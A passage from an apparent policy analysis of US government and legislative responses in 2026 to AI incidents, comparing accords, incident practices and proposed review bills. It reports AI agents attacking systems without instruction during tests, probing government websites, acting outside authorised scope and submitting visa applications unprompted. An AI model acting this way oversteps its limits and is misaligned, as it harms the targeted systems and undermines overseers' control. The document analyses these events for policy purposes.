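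If both models had the same number of runs, each had at least 48, the smallest number that gives both percentages. With 48 runs each, one model attacked 14 times and the other 3. Even in a sample that small, two equally prone models would show a gap this wide less than 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006), so the difference between the models is probably real. The rates are harder to apply outside the test, because they depend on the scenario and on the missing filters.

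AISI's earlier cyber ranges measured what a model could do when testers told it to attack. The Hugging Face breach and the September result concern what a model does without that instruction, and existing laws are poorly suited to this kind of danger.

### Pauses, inquiries and no known order

OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions itself. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. In late September it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

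The official responses were milder:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | None by itself |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | None |
| 30 September | An official confirmed a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Possible enforcement, but not under a national security law |
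| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter | None |
| 16 October | Three agencies published practices for handling incidents | None |
| 5 November | The Justice Department announced its own AI task force | Coordinates cases under existing law |

Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the inquiry wasn't a response to the attack.

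The government could have issued a secret order, since "is informed" letters are private. The NSA may also have designated Astra a covered frontier model under the August framework, though the designation would not have required OpenAI to do anything.

BIS could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic. Astra's Critical rating would have strengthened the claim that a foreign intelligence service could do serious damage with the model. But the evidence from July and September didn't show that such a service was likely to get access. That evidence also gave little support for an order under IEEPA, which requires a threat with a substantial foreign source, because the Hugging Face attack came from an American company's own test.

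The purchasing laws come closer to applying. An agency that runs Astra on its network has an interest in whether the model attacks systems outside its task, and the D.C. Circuit had just read section 4713 broadly in the Anthropic case. However, that section concerns what a "person" might do to a product, so the agency would have had to blame OpenAI's training of the model, and no agency is known to have tried this.

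The government could also have used section 705 of the DPA to demand incident records from developers. That would have been a fairly modest step, and the DPA was in force throughout the autumn.

OpenAI's cooperation may best explain the contrast with June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes officials spending a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its model voluntarily before they imposed export controls. OpenAI restricted Astra without a public fight, so officials had less reason to compel it. If this explanation is right, the developer's attitude influenced the government's response more than the strength of the evidence did.

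### The accord and the incident practices

The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump calls it "morally binding". Reuters, citing a White House statement, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

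These milestones could improve the companies' testing, especially if auditors look for the kind of behaviour AISI found. But none requires an auditor to report a bad result to an agency, or a company to take any specific action in response. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, was not among the six.

The incident practices are more specific. CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten of them for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, they concern a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The Hugging Face breach appears to fit this definition well.

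The agencies advise developers to give agents as little access as their tasks require, test the controls before relying on them, and restart an agent only after checking that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run or evaluation begins. After an incident or near miss, the developer should preserve the evidence, voluntarily share details with CAISSI and the NSA, and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

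A future law could use the definition of a control incident as a trigger, but no legal power currently depends on it. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Most of the October practices would remain advice even if the bill passed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers and others (post reproduced in AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The force reports to him and his chief of staff. Under its charter, it is to review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and to recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities" (Wall Street Journal, as reported in Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force”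 to ensure America dominates in AI*). The reported parts of the charter give it no new power over developers.

The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027 if the count began when it adopted the charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

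*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, is to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system could give a company like Amazon a proper channel for its next report.

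The consequences for a company that ignores the warning are less clear. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Michael thinks export controls can make developers comply (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But those controls belong to the Commerce Department, which has no one among the Force's leaders, and section 744.22 concerns foreign military intelligence, not late filings.

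The Justice Department's task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, serve as the department's contact with the Force and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force may be most useful against people who misuse models, because federal computer crime law generally requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. That would be hard to establish if AI agents broke into a company without instructions.

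### Proposals for attaching consequences to findings

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, according to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the NSA and others to write regulations for "covered foundation models". Before releasing such a model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

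The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to test whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

The bill would therefore give a finding legal weight without an official having to connect it to a foreign buyer or a scarce material. Executive Order 14409 has no path for chemical and biological findings, and the bill would restore one.

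The AI Security and Innovation Act is much more modest. It would write CAISI's existing work into law, but developers would still be free to ignore the centre's findings. The bill's text raises CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted more but could not formally offer the amendments. The bill also orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority.

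The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Private auditors supervised by Commerce would check developers' safety plans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require two audits a year. Transformer notes that a company would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also block state laws on model development for three years.

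Two other bills drew on the Hugging Face attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that one would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The other is the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to it.

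Rasser proposed a review agency with its own legal authority. It would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, and could start a 72-hour emergency review if a credible, acute threat appeared later. After that review it could issue a temporary order. An independent validation and a written determination would have to follow within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. Rasser's remedies increase with the danger:

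- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use.
- For moderate help with misuse, the agency allows release with narrower access and better logging.
- For a high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass, it restricts access temporarily and requires a fix.
- For an acute national security threat, it issues an emergency order and involves other agencies in a classified review.

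| Proposal | What a bad finding could lead to | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Conditions on release | Referred to two House committees in November |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Advice | The House Science Committee considered it in late June |
| Great American AI Act | Advice from a compulsory auditor | A draft from 4 June, not introduced by mid-July |
| "Kill switch" bill | Shutdown or restriction | Announced in July |
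| FRONTIER Act | Depends on the final text | Subramanyam sought a committee vote in September |
| Rasser's agency | Graded orders with deadlines | An essay from July, not a bill |

None of the bills appears to have become law by December. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer announced with his review bill, went to the House Oversight Committee on 1 October.

### The June claim under the November bill

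Applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American AI Security Act would have changed a lot before their launch and very little afterwards.

1. Commerce's regulations would probably have covered both models, given their cyber abilities.
2. To launch on 9 June after a full 30-day review, Anthropic would have had to give the NSA access by 10 May. If the NSA used its extension, the date would have been 10 April.
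3. The NSA would have measured the underlying model's abilities and perhaps recommended stronger safeguards. It could easily have missed Amazon's technique, because government and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5.
4. Anthropic could have launched once it had followed the recommendations, or once the NSA had missed its deadline.
5. Amazon's claim would have arrived two days after the launch. The bill's reported terms provide no way to suspend a model already on the market, so officials who wanted to act would have been back to export controls.
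6. Anthropic's new classifier might have counted as a substantial modification. If so, a second review could have kept the repaired Fable 5 offline until late July or even late August, whereas Commerce actually lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

The last problem seems easy to fix. Commerce could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards, or the NSA could approve them quickly.

The earlier review would still have helped. When Amazon called, the NSA would have had its own record of what the models could do, and officials could have checked the claim against it. The NSA would also have seen Anthropic's deployment plans, which might have revealed the dispute over foreign partners before the launch.

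### The June claim under Rasser's procedure

If Rasser's agency had existed, Amazon's chief executive could have taken the report there instead of to the Treasury Secretary. If the agency had started its emergency review on Thursday 11 June, the 72 hours would have ended on Sunday 14 June. Both models would presumably have stayed online until then, because the temporary order comes after the review.

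Three days is very little time to test a frontier model, but Rasser responds that the agency would only check one specific claim against results it already held. In this case, it would have checked whether Amazon's technique worked and whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 could produce the same output without it. A small team could probably have done that over a weekend.

If other models had matched the output, the technique would have looked like a narrow jailbreak, and the agency would have ordered a repair and monitoring. If the technique had also exposed abilities that other models lacked, the agency could have restricted Fable 5 while letting vetted partners keep Mythos 5. Neither result would have required Anthropic to lock out its own foreign engineers.

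Rasser's procedure might not have been faster. An order on 14 June would have required a written determination only by 14 July, two weeks after Commerce lifted its restrictions. The procedure's benefits would have been a narrower order, stated reasons and a decision that a court could examine. Waiting 72 hours would also be risky if a jailbreak really did let anyone attack a power grid, so Congress might want to allow a shorter wait in the worst cases.

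The proposal leaves BIS's letter power in place, so an impatient administration could still bypass the agency unless Congress made the new procedure exclusive.

The Hugging Face attack would be harder for either scheme to prevent, because it happened during an evaluation, and a review before release starts too late to contain agents still being tested. Containment rules like those Subramanyam wants address that problem more directly.

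### Objections to mandatory review

A review of up to 60 days would delay useful products. AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, so a two-month delay could cut the lead of publicly available closed models to two to five months. Defenders would have to wait too, unless Commerce let them use the model during the review. Rasser replies that the review would run largely alongside the testing developers already do, and that companies can plan for a scheduled delay, unlike the 18-day shutdown. This is persuasive for major releases but less so for frequent updates, so the meaning of "substantial modification" matters a lot.

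Allowing a model's release when the government misses its deadline limits the delay, but an understaffed NSA could then let a dangerous model through by default. The opposite rule would let officials block a model by doing nothing. Agencies often miss deadlines, so the bill's choice seems reasonable if Congress funds enough testers.

Political capture is a more serious worry. The Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA's double role under the June order. Gottheimer's bill partly addresses this objection by having Commerce write the regulations, but Commerce and the NSA both answer to the President. Gottheimer would not rely on outside testers as a check because, he argues, they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

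Rasser would add fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings, competing outside evaluators and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. He argues that capture already happened in June, when a competitor's private report led to a shutdown without independent validation. Publishing the agency's findings would probably protect it better than fixed terms would. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield an agency's single director from dismissal by the President, and the Court has since been generally skeptical of such protections.

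Cost is the weakest objection on the merits, though it may be the hardest to overcome in Congress. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. That is about 3% of the $2.68 billion that Senate appropriators proposed for CISA in November, but more than four times the ceiling that limited the AI Security and Innovation Act.

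The administration's main objection is competition with China. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump argues more regulation would hold America back, and that Clayton rejects a pause because other countries would keep developing AI. Scott Kupor, another leader of the Force, likewise said that no "magical kill switch" would stop America's adversaries, according to MeriTalk. These are good arguments against halting development, but a review before release would let companies keep building their next models.

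Gottheimer says his bill is meant to help America "win the race the right way". Rasser argues that sudden shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese models, while a trusted review could help sell American ones. He compares such a review to FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, which spared agencies from repeating the same checks. However, FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months.

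The evidence on competitiveness is mixed so far. Harris and Cho's policy brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found that the government's actions against Anthropic had made contractors cautious but had also led to a surge in public use of Claude. That surge is weak evidence about foreign businesses, which have more reason to fear another export order.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and need to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This may improve the chances of mandatory review. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September, though Trump could still veto any bill that passes. In November, Gottheimer was already discussing what the next Congress might do.
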